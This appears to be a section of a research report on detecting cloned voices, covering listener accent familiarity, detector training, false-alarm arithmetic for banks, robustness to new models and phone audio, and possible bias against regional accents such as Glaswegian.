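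Unfamiliar accents can also make a synthetic voice more convincing. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that British participants thought a synthetic video of a witness was less likely to be fake when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one. They may have been less able to hear flaws in an accent they knew less well. But Lavan and colleagues' British listeners found British voices more real than American ones, whether human or synthetic, so familiarity does not consistently make voices sound more or less real.

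Listeners who know an accent seem to be better at spotting a bad imitation of it. Goodman and Foley (2025), in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, asked people to identify speakers faking accents from Britain and Ireland. Listeners who had one of the seven accents in the study were correct roughly 64% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% to 57% for everyone else. People from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow accounted for the advantage, while speakers of Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England, did no better than outsiders. However, only 34 listeners were from Glasgow, and human mimics and speech models probably make different mistakes.

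Familiarity with an accent therefore seems to help people notice when it is wrong, but it may make them trust a synthetic voice when the accent is right. The Dundonian recordings are closest to the second case, but the dialect in them came from real speakers. A better test for the Glasgow project would be to play Glaswegians and outsiders the same sentences from real people, an untrained model and a fine-tuned one, then ask separately about the speaker's identity, the accent and whether the voice is human.

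### How a detector learns

A detector is a program that scores how likely a recording is to be synthetic. Developers train it on clips labelled as genuine or synthetic, adjusting its parameters slightly whenever it scores a genuine clip too high or a synthetic one too low. Müller and Choong's detector starts from wav2vec 2.0, a network that has already learned general patterns in speech, and adds a smaller network, AASIST, that makes the decision.

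Training does not specify which features of the audio the network should use. It may learn to detect faint traces left by the synthesis, but it can also learn that the genuine clips happened to have more room noise. A network that relies on room noise can mistake a genuine recording made in a quiet room for a synthetic one.

The user then must choose a threshold above which the program raises an alarm. Suppose a detector scores 100 genuine and 100 synthetic clips. With a low threshold, it flags 12 genuine clips and misses 2 synthetic ones. With a high threshold, it flags 2 and misses 12. At a threshold in between, it flags 5 and misses 5, so its equal error rate is 5%. The equal error rate is convenient for comparing detectors, but a bank would not necessarily want to use that threshold.

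The main shared test is ASVspoof 5, a public challenge introduced in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024). It uses recordings from many speakers in varied conditions, along with synthetic speech contributed by volunteers. According to *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), it uses eight synthesis or conversion methods for training, eight for development and sixteen for the final test. The test methods are new to the detector, so it cannot do well just by memorising the training ones. Wang and colleagues report that the synthetic speech badly disrupted the organisers' baseline detectors, and that the challenge entries did much better than those baselines.

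### Mostly false alarms

Suppose a bank receives a million calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice. It sets its detector to the threshold where it misses 5% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 5% of real ones (an equal error rate of 5%).

| | Calls | Flagged as synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | 100 | 95 |
| Genuine callers | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or about one in 527. A detector with an equal error rate of 1% would catch 99 clones and flag 9,999 genuine callers, so about one alarm in 102 would be correct.

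The same detector would look much better on ASVspoof 5. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) lists 138,688 genuine and 542,086 synthetic clips in the test set. With error rates of 5%, nearly 99% of the alarms would be correct because most of the clips are synthetic.

The bank can raise its threshold. If this reduced the false alarm rate to 0.1% but caught only 60 of the 100 clones, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 18 would be correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm only leads an employee to ring the customer back, but such an alarm would be a poor reason to freeze an account.

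### New models, fine-tuned models and telephone calls

Detectors' accuracy varies widely on speech unlike their training data. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only about 84% on speech from models that predict audio codes and from diffusion models, which build up sound by gradually removing noise. *AUDDT* (2025) tested one existing detector on many collections of synthetic speech and reported an average accuracy of 70.7%.

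*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of new models more directly. A simple classifier separated real from cloned voices with 80% to 93% accuracy when it had trained on the same synthesisers, and 53% to 71% when it had not. Dedicated detectors are stronger but, according to the paper, face the same problem. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026), a Brazilian test of political speech, the share of fakes one detector caught differed by 52 percentage points between synthesis models.

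No published test seems to cover models fine-tuned for an accent. A LoRA adapter on the part that predicts audio codes leaves the decoder unchanged, so a detector that relies on the decoder's traces may still recognise the speech. However, when the *Geometry-Limited* experiment ran real recordings through a network that only rebuilt the sound, its classifier could separate them from the originals with just 58% to 62% accuracy, compared with 73% to 86% for clones. Much of the difference it detected in clones therefore probably came from other features, perhaps the voice or the pronunciation, which an accent adapter could change.

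There is also little direct evidence on telephone calls. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) explains that ASVspoof 5 includes clips compressed in various ways to imitate transmission and storage. But an overall score on that mixture does not show how a detector performs on a mobile call with a poor connection. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection methods work after the event, when the victim may already have paid.

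Noise reduction could be a particular problem because it can make detectors mistake real speech for fake. *AUDDT* reports that its detector classified 82% of real recordings as fake after they were cleaned up by speech-enhancement software. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, one enhancement program led to false alarms on 98.9% of genuine recordings. Many phones and meeting apps also clean up speech, though often less heavily, so a detector could flag an honest caller because of their phone.

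### Could a real accent trigger an alarm?

A detector trained mainly on mainstream English may misclassify a real Glaswegian's speech as synthetic. Because the training set contained few genuine examples of the accent, the rolled r or unfamiliar rhythm might resemble a synthesis fault. The opposite error is also possible if most of the synthetic training speech sounded American. The detector could then learn to associate a strong regional accent with real speech, making an accurate Glasgow clone harder to catch.

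*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant study, tested Resemble AI's detector on 10,240 clips from eight cloning systems, based on speakers from 30 US states. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between any two regional, age or gender groups. However, most of the authors work for Resemble AI. All the clips were also synthetic, so the study measures how often the detector misses clones but not how often it flags real speech as fake. Cloning may also have weakened the regional accents in the clips.

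*SCDF* (2025) found no significant difference between languages in the detectors' scores for real recordings, although scores for fakes did differ. This is mildly encouraging, but a detector that treats English and German equally can still have trouble with Scottish English. *AUDDT* reports 96% accuracy for "accented English", but the dataset behind that figure, HABLA, contains Latin American Spanish.

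The concern is reasonable because detectors have treated other groups unequally. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an analysis in which detectors wrongly flagged men more often than women. It also notes that an equal error rate does not show how errors are distributed between groups. Two accents could each have an equal error rate of 5%, but at different thresholds. If the bank used the mainstream accent's threshold for everyone, it might flag 10% of genuine Glasgow callers, so 1,000 in every 10,000 would face extra checks instead of 500.

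Whether this happens is unknown, but a fairly simple test could settle it. Researchers would record real speakers with several accents reading the same sentences on the same phones and connection. They would add clones from ordinary and fine-tuned models, after local listeners had confirmed that the clones kept the accents. They would set a single detection threshold before testing and report false alarms and missed clones separately for each accent.

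The test would need about 430 people per accent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 5% to 10%. Recording 43 people ten times each would be much less informative, because a detector that wrongly flags someone once will probably flag them again.
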